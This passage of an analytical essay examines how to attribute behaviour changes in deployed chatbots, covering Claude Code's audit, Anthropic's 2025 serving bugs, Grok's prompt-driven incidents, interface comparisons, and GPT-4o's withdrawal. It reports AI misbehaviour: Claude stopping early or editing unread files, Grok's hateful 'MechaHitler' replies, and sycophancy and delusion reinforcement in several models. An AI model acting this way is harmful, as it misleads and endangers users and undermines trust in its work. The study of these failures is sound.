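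The audit also has problems. The team's work changed during the same weeks. They ran one to three sessions at a time in February, and five to ten or more across ten projects in early March. Judging by the percentages, they made about 1,200 edits in the first period and about 14,900 in the third, so the good first period is a small sample of different work. The number of files read per edit had already fallen from 21.8 in the last days of January to 6.3 in the first week of February, before any of the proposed causes, so it evidently varies a lot with the task. The team also wrote a program to catch Claude stopping early or asking permission to continue. It triggered 173 times after March 8 and never before, but they wrote it in response to this behavior, so it may not have been running earlier.

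The audit still has some value, because a fivefold rise in edits to unread files is hard to explain by workload alone. But at least four things changed between the two periods it compares (the model, the reasoning mode, the effort setting and the work), and Laurenzo's logs can't show how much each contributed.

### Claude's serving bugs of 2025

In early August 2025, some users reported that Claude's answers had become worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company at first found these reports hard to tell from the usual variation in feedback. It began investigating at the end of the month, when the reports had become more frequent, and found three bugs in the serving software.

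One was the routing error, which sent some Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a different context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once. According to InfoQ, the 16% figure is the share of Sonnet 4 requests affected in the worst hour, on August 31, not an average over the episode. The routing was also "sticky", so a user whose first request went to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again. Sticky routing concentrates the errors on a few users while others notice nothing, so each group doubts the other's reports.

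A second bug came from a faulty setting on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. It caused errors during text generation that put unexpected characters in the answers. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from August 25 to 28, and Sonnet 4 until September 2.

The third bug was the hardest to find. It affected the sampling logic, which often discards all but the few most likely tokens before picking the next one. Finding those tokens exactly takes time, so Anthropic used a faster approximate method. On August 25 it released new code for this step, which triggered a hidden bug in the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip. An error in this step can make the software choose a poor token even when the model's weights ranked the tokens correctly. Anthropic confirmed the bug in Haiku 3.5 and reversed the change there on September 4. It reversed the change for Opus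 3 on September 12, after noticing that users' complaints matched the bug. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

That last step made sense as engineering, but it was poor experimental practice because, even if Sonnet 4 users were happier afterwards, nobody can tell whether the bug had been affecting them.

Anthropic attributed all three faults to causes outside the weights. Two of them corrupted the model's output before it reached the user. The third, a routing error, is less clear-cut. Kellogg (2025) guessed in *Anthropic full postmortem* that the long-context servers ran a version of the model with different training. If so, the bug effectively gave affected customers a different model. Kellogg had no inside information and may be wrong.

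### Grok in May 2025

The changes to Grok were much cruder. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, 2025, someone at xAI changed the system prompt of the Grok account that answers questions on the social network X. The account then began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions, including ones about a baseball player's salary and the names of HBO's streaming service. According to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, xAI said the change had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and had bypassed its review process. The company restored the old prompt and promised to start publishing Grok's system prompts on GitHub.

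The symptoms fit this explanation. The fixation began overnight, concerned a single topic and appeared regardless of what people had asked. Experts who spoke to 404 Media suspected the system prompt before xAI confirmed it, since editing the prompt is the quickest way to change a chatbot's output. But the symptoms alone don't prove it, because a model can be made to fixate on a topic in other ways. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* recalled Golden Gate Claude, a version of Claude that Anthropic had deliberately made obsessed with the bridge without using a prompt. Platformer also warned against relying on what Grok told a sociologist was its altered prompt, because chatbots make such things up.

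The system prompt also doesn't explain everything Grok did that spring. In February xAI had reversed another unapproved edit, which had kept Grok from using sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. But according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), tests in April found that Grok no longer named the two men as major sources of disinformation, although xAI maintained that the prompt hadn't changed. Either xAI had also changed another layer, such as the weights, or Grok was finding different material when it searched, and a published prompt would not have shown which.

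### Sixteen hours in July

Over the July 4 weekend, Musk announced that Grok was much improved, and xAI added a line to Grok's published prompt telling it not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect" if it could support them. On July 8, Grok's account praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted the line the same day and then disabled the account's text replies. Early reports, including Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025), treated the published line as the likely cause.

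xAI's explanation, four days later, was different. In the statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the company reported that an update to code upstream of the bot, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7, had brought back a set of outdated instructions. They were live for 16 hours. xAI had then run "multiple ablations and experiments" and identified three lines as responsible, which Willison (2025) reprinted. The first told Grok to tell it like it is and not be afraid to offend people who are politically correct. The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third asked it to answer like a human and be engaging.

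The proposed mechanism is believable. A bot told to match the tone of a thread will match a hateful one, and the first line removes a reason to hold back. The mechanism also implies that the prompt alone wasn't enough, since Grok needed users' extremist posts to echo. However, xAI gave no figures and didn't report whether any of the three lines would have caused the problem alone.

xAI evidently didn't blame the line it had published. The record of edits reproduced by Neumann, Pi and Singh (2026), in *Who Controls the Conversation?*, shows that it added a milder version on July 12, allowing politically incorrect answers if they were "well substantiated".

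### Was it "independent of the underlying language model"?

xAI's statement also contained a stronger claim. The root cause, in the wording quoted by Wccftech's *Grok Meltdown*, was "independent of the underlying language model that powers @grok". This could mean that xAI didn't change the weights that night, which may well be true. It could also mean that the model had nothing to do with the result, and for that xAI has offered no evidence.

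An ablation on one model shows which lines affect that model's behavior. Finding out how much the effect depends on the model requires testing the same lines on another one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in hostile threads Grok writes hateful replies 1% of the time without the three lines and 12% of the time with them, while another company's model goes from 0% to 1%. The lines add 11 percentage points in Grok and 1 in the other model, so 10 of the 11 points depend on the combination of the lines with Grok. xAI's ablations would look the same if every model went from 1% to 12%.

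Several people doubted that the prompt was enough to explain Grok's behavior. In *No, Grok, No*, the blogger thezvi was "very confident" that adding the published line to the system prompt of ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini would not have caused anything similar, and thought extra training was the most likely explanation. That opinion was about a different line and came before xAI named the other three, so it doesn't directly contradict the company. Czopek (2025), a fact-checker at PolitiFact, concluded that Grok's training and the material it draws on had probably played a role. xAI's first reactions also focused on the model. The company mentioned improving the model's training in its July 8 statement, and Musk wrote the next day that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which describes a tendency of the model more than a fault in upstream code.

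The New York Times ran the closest thing to an outside test. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, reporters sent Grok 41 questions from a University of Chicago political survey through its API, repeating them with system prompts xAI had used on different dates. By the July 11 prompt, more than half of the answers had moved to the right. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok without the prompts gave more neutral answers.

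This is good evidence that xAI's prompts changed Grok's politics, since the reporters varied only the prompt. But the model itself also seems to have shaped the answers, because some moved left. If the prompts simply dictated the answers, a push to the right should have moved nearly all of them to the right. The Times tested only Grok, and it used survey questions rather than hostile threads. Nobody appears to have published a test of xAI's prompts on another company's models, although the prompts are public and the test would be inexpensive.

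The recovery doesn't settle the matter either, because too much changed at once, as with OpenAI's prompt patch for GPT-4o. By the time Grok's text replies came back, xAI had removed the old instructions and rebuilt the surrounding system. It had also been due to release a new model, Grok 4, on the evening of July 9. Grok 4 then had what Willison (2025) called the "Hitler surname problem". To fix it, xAI added an instruction not to trust outside sources about Grok's identity, which suggests that the model was looking itself up online and finding posts about its predecessor. The new weights would then have picked up the old behavior from web content in their context.

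### What outsiders could check

Almost all of the detailed evidence in these cases comes from companies that had reasons to blame a prompt or a server rather than the model's weights. A fault in the weights takes longer to repair and casts doubt on everything the company sells under the model's name. Blaming an unnamed employee or outdated code is even more convenient. Anthropic also faced suspicion that it was saving on computing power, and it has stated that it never lowers quality because of demand.

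Parts of the accounts do go against the companies' interests, which makes those parts easier to believe. Anthropic admitted that it had knowingly traded some quality for speed and that its tests had missed the other two problems. xAI doesn't always blame the prompt. When Grok 4 was found searching for Musk's opinions before answering, the company said that "a fix to the underlying model" was on the way, according to The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* (2025).

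How much an outsider could verify varies a great deal:

| Claim | Check open to outsiders |
|---|---|
| Lower effort made Claude Code worse | Set the effort back to high and repeat the same tasks |
| The length limit cost 3% | Add the line and repeat the tasks, though Anthropic doesn't name the evaluation |
| Serving bugs damaged answers in 2025 | Only the symptoms, such as stray characters |
| xAI's published prompts shifted Grok's answers | Run the old prompts through the API, as the Times did |
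| Three outdated lines caused the July episode | Test the lines on any model, but not whether Grok was running them |
| The weights stayed the same | None |

The check on the length limit is practical because Claude Code runs on the user's own machine and includes its system prompt. Several users in the discussion under Cherny's post described editing that prompt in their own copies.

xAI's promise to publish Grok's prompts helped less than it might have. In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, Willison searched the published history for the line about offending people who are politically correct and didn't find it. xAI was updating the repository by hand, and the instructions xAI blamed had reached Grok by another path. Reporters who read the repository that week therefore blamed the only suspicious line they could see. xAI was still publishing more than some competitors. The Future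 of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found that OpenAI and Google DeepMind disclosed no system prompts for their leading models.

xAI also removed many of Grok's offensive posts in July, and X appears to have deleted the "white genocide" replies in May. That was reasonable as moderation, but it took away the record from which a researcher could have worked out how often Grok misbehaved, in which kinds of thread, and whether it had started before 11 p.m. on July 7.

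## Can an unaffected interface show what caused a change?

Most providers offer their models through more than one interface, usually a website or phone app for the public and an API for developers. If a change reaches only one of them, the other can serve as a comparison group. Anthropic reasoned this way in April 2026, when it found no fault in its API and looked for one in Claude Code. Outsiders can make similar comparisons with an account on each interface.

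### Subtracting what would have happened anyway

The usual method is difference-in-differences:

effect = (affected after − affected before) − (comparison after − comparison before)

Suppose the kitchen firm's assistant answers customers in a chat window and by email, and the provider updates only the model behind the chat window. Over the next month, wrongly granted refunds rise from 10% to 30% in chat and from 12% to 17% by email. The update can't have caused the rise in email. Perhaps more people are returning Christmas presents in January. If those returns also added 5 percentage points in chat, the update accounts for the other 15.

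The method assumes that, without the update, the chat and email rates would have changed by the same amount, even if they started at different levels. Statisticians call this assumption parallel trends. Nobody can observe how the chat rate would have changed without the update, so researchers check whether the two rates moved together in earlier months. If they had risen and fallen together for half a year, they would probably have continued to do so.

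### Grok's web and API scores

Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) collected data of this kind on Grok for *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*. They asked chatbots to rate from 0 to 100 how well science supports a claim based on the writings of Frank Salter, an ethnonationalist author. The claim is roughly that evolution favors groups that protect their shared gene pool from migration and mixing. Mainstream evolutionary biology rejects this claim. They also used two control statements, one about natural selection and one about a discredited theory of inheritance. Every model rated these correctly on every date, so none had become bad at biology in general.

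Grok 4's average scores for Salter's claim in autumn 2025 were:

| Interface | October 27 to November 3 | November 8 to 11 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 33.2 | 71.0 | +37.8 |
| API | 24.8 | 24.8 | 0 |

The difference-in-differences estimate is 37.8 − 0, or 37.8 points, for whatever changed on the web side between the two rounds.

The steady API score makes it unlikely that the web score changed because the researchers asked the question differently or because xAI changed the Grok 4 model it served to developers. But it is little help in judging whether the web score would have changed anyway. Developers normally call the model without live search, so the API score would not be expected to change much from week to week. Grok on the web can search the internet and X, so a burst of posts about migration could have changed only the web score. There was also only one round before the change,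 too few to check whether the two scores usually moved together.

API scores in this study sometimes changed too. Gemini 2.0 Flash averaged 63.3 in the first round and 40.0 in late November, under the same fixed model name. Either Google changed something or the researchers changed their procedure after the first round, which they describe as exploratory.

The size of the estimate is also uncertain. Web scores in the first round ranged from 10 to 92, and the paper doesn't give the number of web runs. With 15 runs, as in a later round, the first average would have a margin of error of about 17 points either way. With five, the margin would be about 38 points, as large as the estimated effect. The change in spread is more convincing than the change in the average. All the web scores in the second round fell between 70 and 75, which is very unlikely to happen by chance if the scores still varied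 as widely as in the first round.

### A new prompt or a new model?

Scarso and colleagues describe the change as a silent patch to Grok's configuration. They note that Elon Musk shared a post about an update to Grok's system prompts on November 7, but they say they don't know how or why xAI made the change.

Their own figures suggest another explanation, that the website had begun to use a different model. In late November they tested more versions of Grok. Through the API, Grok 4 scored 24.2, Grok 4 Fast 70.0 and Grok 4.1 Fast 74.8. (The "Fast" models are cheaper versions, tested in the mode that answers without reasoning first.) The web score of 71.0 is close to the Fast models' scores and far from Grok 4's.

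xAI was in fact changing the model at the time. According to xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company carried out a "silent rollout" of early versions of Grok 4.1 from November 1 to 14, sending them a growing share of requests on its website, on X and in its apps. The second round of testing falls entirely within those dates, and the first overlaps them by three days. Grok 4.1 wasn't available through the API when it launched, as VentureBeat's *Musk's xAI launches Grok 4.1 with lower hallucination rate on the web* reported, which would explain why the API score didn't move. When the researchers tested Grok 4.1 Fast on the web in late November, it scored 71.7, almost the same as the unexplained 71.0.

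A change of model is therefore the likelier explanation, but this is an inference, because xAI hasn't published which model answered the researchers.

Some details don't fit this explanation. According to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast* (2025), all users had been getting Grok 4 Fast in some modes since September 19. If the researchers' first web runs went to that model, they should already have scored about 70. A mixture of Grok 4 and Grok 4 Fast doesn't fit the first round either. To average 33.2, about 19% of the runs would have had to go to Grok 4 Fast, which would give a standard deviation of about 18 points, but the actual one was 30.6. Also, no version of Grok scored as high as 92 through the API. Something else on the website, perhaps search results or the system prompt, must have been affecting the scores in October.

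The distinction between a prompt change and a model change is also not always clear. Grok 4 Fast uses the same weights whether or not it reasons before answering, and xAI switches between the two modes with system prompts. Through the API, it scored 54.0 with reasoning and 70.0 without. A prompt edit that turned off reasoning could therefore have raised its score by 16 points with no change in the weights.

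Several kinds of evidence could decide the matter:

- xAI's routing records would show which model answered on each date.
- xAI publishes system prompts for its website and for X, according to the Future of Life Institute. A relevant edit dated between November 3 and 8 would support the prompt explanation. The absence of one would mean little, because Willison found in July 2025 that text xAI blamed for Grok's behavior was missing from the published history.
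- Researchers could run the October and November prompts on both Grok 4 and a Fast model through the API, much as the New York Times replayed old prompts in the test The Decoder described. If the score follows the prompt whichever model they use, the prompt is responsible. If it follows the model, the model is.
- Stored web answers on unrelated subjects, such as cooking, would help too. A new model would probably change those answers, while an edit about political claims would mostly leave them alone.

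Researchers can run the replay only while xAI still serves the old models. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) found that Grok 3 took a position in at most 8% of its first answers about abortion in February 2026, and that Grok 4.3 did so for 34% of strongly liberal users in July. The study could not establish whether xAI had intended the change, and nobody can now ask Grok 3 new questions.

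By mid-February 2026 the web score had fallen again. Grok 4.1 Fast still scored 75.0 through the API, but on the web it averaged 5.5, answering 0 in thirteen of fifteen runs and 40 and 42 in the other two. The difference-in-differences since late November is −66.4 points. Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a breakdown, because the web versions that reason before answering gave moderate scores with explanations. But Grok still rated the control statements correctly, so a general breakdown seems unlikely. xAI may have added an instruction about claims of this kind, or the model may have rejected the claim.

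### ChatGPT in the app and through the API

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in both the ChatGPT app and the API. They ran 14 conversations of 20 turns each for every combination of model and interface, 56 in total. Another model, Kimi K2, played a trusting user who was becoming manic, exploring a conspiracy theory or developing an odd idea. For the app, research assistants copied the messages back and forth by hand.

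Two human graders and GPT-5 marked each reply for harmful behaviors, such as flattery and reinforcing delusions, and for helpful ones, such as pushing back and suggesting outside help. They gave each instance a strength from 1 to 3, and one reply could contain several instances. The human graders' average scores per turn were:

| Behavior | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
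| Harmful | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Helpful | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on both interfaces. GPT-4o behaved much worse through the API than in the app, while GPT-5 behaved slightly better through the API. Flattery hardly differed between interfaces. Most of the gap between GPT-4o's interfaces came from reinforcing delusions (6.59 through the API and 3.57 in the app) and escalating the drama of the conversation.

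These figures also show how the parallel trends assumption can fail. Moving from GPT-4o to GPT-5 lowered the harmful score by 10.75 points through the API and by 5.14 in the app. Suppose a researcher didn't know that both interfaces had received the new model and used the API as an unaffected comparison. The estimated effect would be −5.14 − (−10.75), or +5.61, and the researcher would wrongly conclude that something in the app had made ChatGPT more harmful.

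The figures are rough because each group has 14 conversations. GPT-4o's gap of 5.3 points between interfaces has a margin of error of about 3.9 points if the conversations are independent. GPT-5's gap of 0.3 points could easily be due to chance.

The two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across the eight behaviors and 0.52 for the harmful and helpful totals. The correlation for harmful advice was only 0.09. Random disagreement usually hides differences rather than creating them, so a bias shared by both graders would be a bigger problem. The assistants who copied messages into the app knew which model they were using. Grading the transcripts with GPT-5 gave the same overall pattern, although half of them contained GPT-5's own replies.

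The comparison also assumes that the app and the API ran the same model. According to OpenAI's documentation, the API names that Kirgis and colleagues used match the models in ChatGPT, but the app and API versions could still differ in training, numerical precision, system prompts or safety filters. ChatGPT could also route sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, and there was no sign that the API did this. The conversations in this comparison were sensitive, so another model may have written some of the app's "GPT-4o" replies.

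The timing within conversations is only weak evidence of the cause. GPT-4o began with much less delusion reinforcement and escalation in the app than through the API, but the gap closed after about turn 15. One grader noted that the app recommended professional help early on and then abruptly started to escalate. A router that used a safer model at first could cause this, but so could a system prompt that lost influence as the conversation grew longer.

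The API requests went through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to many providers. Scarso and colleagues had stopped using it because its scores differed by up to 10 points from those they got directly from the providers. OpenRouter may account for some of the gap between interfaces here too.

### A reversal within two months

Kirgis and colleagues also compared their API results from early October 2025 with mid-August results from SpiralBench, the benchmark they had adapted. On the same 14 opening prompts, GPT-5's harmful score in August was about ten times its helpful score. In October the helpful score was higher, by a similar factor in the GPT-5 grader's scores and by a factor of about 2.6 in the human graders' scores.

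GPT-4o is a good comparison group because its API results were about the same on both dates. A change in the grader or the simulated user would probably have moved GPT-4o's scores too, so the reversal most likely came from a change on GPT-5's side.

Kirgis and colleagues present this as a change in behavior while the model and version stayed the same, but they used an alias, gpt-5-chat-latest, which OpenAI describes as pointing to the version currently in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the company updated ChatGPT's default model on October 3 to respond better to people in distress. The model's safety score on a difficult set of mental health conversations rose from 0.273 for the August version to 0.926 for the new one.

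That update probably explains the reversal, provided the October tests came after it. If so, this was an ordinary model swap under an unchanged name. OpenAI published the comparison on October 27, more than three weeks after the change. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimated that the update had cut undesirable responses in real mental health conversations by 65%. The cut was about 90% on the difficult test set, so a benchmark built from difficult cases can exaggerate how much a change matters to most users.

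The update could also distort the comparison between interfaces. If the GPT-5 app conversations took place before October 3 and the API conversations after it, or the other way round, a difference between versions would look like a difference between interfaces.

### Four models and their apps

Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, ran a much larger comparison. They collected 57,000 responses from four models, using posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They measured four kinds of sycophancy:

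- Validation means affirming the user's feelings or behavior.
- Indirectness means softening criticism.
- Framing means accepting the user's description of the situation.
- Moral sycophancy means telling both sides of the same conflict that they weren't at fault.

The table gives the rate in the app minus the rate through the API, in percentage points:

| Model | Validation | Indirectness | Framing | Moral |
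|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | +14.9 | +21.2 | −4.5 | +9.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +11.2 | +31.2 | +15.0 | +16.2 |
| ChatGPT-5.3 | +0.2 | +17.5 | +29.9 | +24.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +1.1 | +5.6 | +1.1 | −39.3 |

The models were generally more sycophantic in their apps than through the API, but DeepSeek showed much less moral sycophancy in its app. It cleared both sides in 43.0% of conflicts there, compared with 82.3% through the API. Setting the API's temperature to zero made little difference to any of the main results, and three separate rounds in the apps gave nearly the same answers.

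The moral results are also the most trustworthy because they needed no AI grader. The models had to choose one of two verdicts, and the researchers compared the two answers on each conflict. GPT-4o graded the other three kinds of sycophancy, and its grades matched human grades poorly. In a sample of 100 responses, it labeled 53% as showing framing sycophancy, while two human graders labeled 31% and 36%.

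Klem and Peters suggest that DeepSeek's app may be more consistent because Chinese culture emphasizes social harmony more. But the same company trained the model behind the API, which was the least consistent of the four. A difference between the two products, such as a system prompt, is a simpler explanation.

For all four kinds of sycophancy, the gap between app and API varied among models far more than chance would produce. So no standard correction can turn an API result into an estimate for the app, and the gap measured on one model is a poor guide to the gap on the next. The effect of context also depended on the model in 2023, when the instruction to think step by step helped one version of GPT-4 but not the next.

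However, the variation doesn't prove that the models would respond differently to the same context. Each company's app has its own system prompt, filters and settings, so the study compares four models in four different contexts. A stronger instruction to be warm in Claude's app than in DeepSeek's, for example, would make the gaps differ even if both models reacted to such instructions the same way. Researchers could separate the two explanations by giving all four models the same set of system prompts through their APIs.

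### The effect of follow-up turns

The software around a model, called a harness or scaffolding, can also change the model's behavior by giving it more chances to reconsider. Jittham (2026) tested this on six older models in *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*. The models judged whether each of 200 hotel reviews, half of them fake, was genuine. A simulated user then told the model it was wrong, whatever it had answered, and asked it to reconsider.

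| Model | Answers reversed | Rise in "truthful" answers, in points | Fall in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 24.5% | 11.0 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 15.5% | 4.0 | 3.5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 21.0% | 12.0 | 5.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31.5% | 14.0 | 8.5 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 26.0% | 11.0 | 6.0 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 34.0% | 15.0 | 7.0 |

All six models got the same follow-up message, so in principle this tests interaction more cleanly than comparing different companies' apps would. DeepSeek V3 reversed its answer more than twice as often as GPT-4.1.

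The paper's figures are inconsistent. GPT-4.1 first called 15 of the 200 reviews fake and then reversed 31 answers. At least 16 of those reversals must have gone from "truthful" to "deceptive", so its share of "truthful" answers should have fallen slightly, but the paper reports a rise of 4 points. The paper also gives an average rise of 12.8 points across the six models, but their individual figures average 11.2. The reversal rates imply an average accuracy loss of about 13 points, not the 6.3 reported.

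The study's main measure is also flawed, because Jittham treats a rise in "truthful" answers as a rise in sycophancy even though the user argued for "deceptive" whenever the model had said "truthful". Giving in to the user could therefore raise or lower the share of "truthful" answers. The reversal rate is a better measure of giving in, if the underlying counts are right. The simulated exchanges also involved no tools or real tasks, so the study is weak evidence about how agents behave in practice.

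### What can spoil the comparison

A comparison group removes only the influences that affect both groups equally. If an app gets new weights and a new system prompt on the same day, difference-in-differences estimates their combined effect but can't separate them. Klem and Peters faced a related problem when OpenAI changed ChatGPT's default model on May 5, 2026, between their two periods of data collection. They avoided it by setting their software to keep selecting the older model.

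When the data come from real customers, people can also move between the groups. Suppose the kitchen firm's chat window and email each serve 100 customers, of whom 20 are insistent. Insistent customers get a refund half the time on either channel, and the rest get one 10% of the time, so the refund rate is 18% on both. Then a rumor spreads that the chat window is generous, and ten insistent customers switch from email to chat. The refund rate rises to 20.9% in chat and falls to 14.4% by email. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of about 6.5 points, although the assistant hasn't changed.

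News coverage can have a similar effect. After the stories about ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025, some people presumably opened the app to see whether it would praise a terrible idea. Companies using the API to sort invoices would have had no reason to do the same. A rise in flattering replies in the app, relative to the API, could then come partly from a change in what app users asked.

Sending the same prompts to both interfaces prevents these two problems, except that a chatbot that searches the web can still read coverage of its own behavior, even if the researcher's question stays the same. Grok 4 apparently read such coverage in July 2025.

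An AI grader can change as well. If the provider updates it between the two rounds, scores may shift even though the replies are no better or worse. Difference-in-differences removes the shift if it is the same size for both groups. But if the new grader is stricter mainly about warm, chatty replies, and the app produces more of those than the API, the shift will look like a change in the app. The best protection is to keep all the transcripts and grade them again with a single dated version of the grader, after removing the date and interface labels.

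## What does withdrawing a model reveal, and what does it put out of reach?

Providers usually announce a model's retirement date in advance, so researchers have time to record the old model's answers, which they can't do before a silent update. But users also have time to act, which can spoil the comparison.

Suppose the kitchen firm learns on September 30 that its model will be withdrawn on November 30. In October a developer rewrites the assistant's instructions to suit the replacement, and a manager who dislikes the replacement moves half the complaints to a rival product. By late November the old model is handling different complaints on instructions written for another model. Comparing the last week of November with the first week of December will miss much of the disruption, because it happened in October. The firm can avoid this by recording its baseline on the day of the notice,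 using the instructions in place that day. OpenAI now lets a customer's software look up a model's shutdown date, so the recording could start automatically.

### Two withdrawals of GPT-4o

OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, first with almost no warning and then with two weeks' notice. On August 7, 2025, GPT-5 became the default model and most users lost access to GPT-4o. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) reports that thousands of people protested within hours, many under the hashtag #Keep4o. Within days OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying subscribers. Altman assured users that they would get ample notice of any later retirement, according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI to retire older ChatGPT models including GPT‑4o on February 13* (2026). GPT-4o stayed in the API, so developers never lost access.

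OpenAI gave notice on January 29, 2026, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, business and education customers could still use it until April 3 inside Custom GPTs, versions of ChatGPT that customers configure themselves.

OpenAI is withdrawing GPT-4o from the API on a separate timetable. In February 2026, it removed only the alias chatgpt-4o-latest, which pointed to the version used in ChatGPT, after roughly three months' notice, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*. OpenAI still serves two dated snapshots, from August and November 2024. On October 14, 2026, it announced that it would shut them down on January 14, 2027, giving about three months' notice instead of the usual minimum of six. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons,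 but its deprecations page gives no such reason for GPT-4o.

The two withdrawals from ChatGPT affected different people. The August switch reached nearly everyone who used the default model. OpenAI (2026) reported that by January only 0.1% of users chose GPT-4o on a given day. The figure is low partly because free users no longer had the option. If one user in twenty paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those who could choose. The people still choosing GPT-4o after six months were probably the most attached to it, so a study of the February withdrawal can't replace a study of the August one.

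GPT-4o's partial return in August also created a comparison group, because free users stayed on GPT-5 while paying users could go back. OpenAI could have compared how the two groups' conversations changed that month. A fair comparison would include all paying users, even those who stayed with GPT-5, because those who went back chose to. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published such a comparison.

### How much less GPT-5 flattered

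OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares sycophancy in GPT-4o and its replacement, gpt-5-main. On a fixed set of test messages, where lower scores mean less sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145 and gpt-5-main scored 0.052. The version of GPT-5 that reasons before answering scored 0.040. In early A/B tests on real conversations, sycophantic replies were 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

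The A/B tests are the better evidence because they used whatever people happened to ask. OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward while training GPT-5, so a good score on a similar test partly shows that the training improved what it rewarded. But the system card doesn't give the initial rate of sycophantic replies, so a 69% drop could mean a fall from 10% to about 3% or from 1% to 0.3%.

The baseline was the most recent GPT-4o, not the April version that OpenAI had rolled back. According to the system card, OpenAI had also adjusted the system prompt of the GPT-4o that stayed in production. GPT-5 was therefore less sycophantic than a model that OpenAI had already toned down. Kirgis and colleagues later found that GPT-5 was also less harmful than GPT-4o.

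### Effects on users

A few researchers have used the withdrawal dates to study users, usually with an interrupted time series. They track a measure for months, estimate its trend before the withdrawal, and check whether its level jumps or its trend changes afterwards.

*Large Language Lovers* (Lee, Bo and colleagues, 2026) analyzes 41,867 posts and comments from r/MyBoyfriendIsAI, a Reddit forum for people with romantic AI companions. It scores how positive each day's text was and how much in control the writers sounded. Neither measure changed much on August 7, but both trends reversed. Positivity had been rising by 0.00017 a day and then began falling by 0.00033 a day, or about 0.03 over 100 days. The sense of control had been rising by 0.00004 a day and then began falling by 0.00015.

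If the forum's users were upset about losing GPT-4o, their mood should have dropped at once and perhaps recovered when the model came back. Instead it declined gradually over months, which could have other causes, such as the routing of sensitive conversations to other models in September or the October update to GPT-5. The analysis compares the forum only with its own past, so it can't separate these causes.

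The way Lee and colleagues collected the posts may also have contributed. Reddit let them retrieve up to 1,000 of the newest posts and up to 1,000 of the highest-scoring ones, and they found more through the users who wrote those. They collected the posts between October and December, so the newest ones all came from after the switch, while posts from before it were more likely to be popular. If popular posts are more cheerful, the forum would seem to turn gloomier even if its mood had not changed.

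In *Disrupted Companionship*, a broader study, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) add the missing comparison. They compiled 30 events on 19 platforms between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed or removed an AI that people used as a companion. They modeled the daily language of each platform's Reddit forum, using other forums to account for wider changes over time. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts rose immediately when the disruptions began. The rises were generally larger when the change cut off more of the relationship. For several measures, they were also larger when the company offered less help with the transition, such as data export or continued access to the old version.

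These results probably exaggerate the effect of a typical model change. Do and colleagues included an event only if a platform or companion disappeared completely or there was a documented negative reaction from users. That rule suits a study of what makes disruptions worse, but it leaves out changes that users took calmly.

### What the protesters wanted

Users' habits and expectations are part of the deployment context, and they remain after a model is withdrawn. After the August switch, members of the companion forums wrote custom instructions and kept "memory documents" to bring back the personality they knew, or moved it to another company's model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* that some users built their own versions of the model before the February withdrawal. After GPT-4o was gone, ChatGPT continued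 people's old conversations with newer models, which had GPT-4o's replies in context and may have picked up some of its manner.

OpenAI said in its January notice that feedback from people who wanted GPT-4o back "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including changes to their personality and more controls over warmth and enthusiasm. The notice doesn't include sycophancy scores for either model.

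When a provider replaces a popular model, users and the provider both start trying to restore what people miss. A comparison made a few months later may show only a small difference between the models because of these efforts.

It is less clear what people were missing. *Adam Newgas's Shortform* gives two lessons OpenAI might draw, one of which is that "A great deal of a model's popularity depends on sycophancy rather than quality". This fits the sequence of events, since OpenAI reduced sycophancy and then received many complaints. But Newgas also thought that OpenAI had botched the launch and left users with lower usage limits and worse models, which would have caused complaints however sycophantic GPT-5 was.

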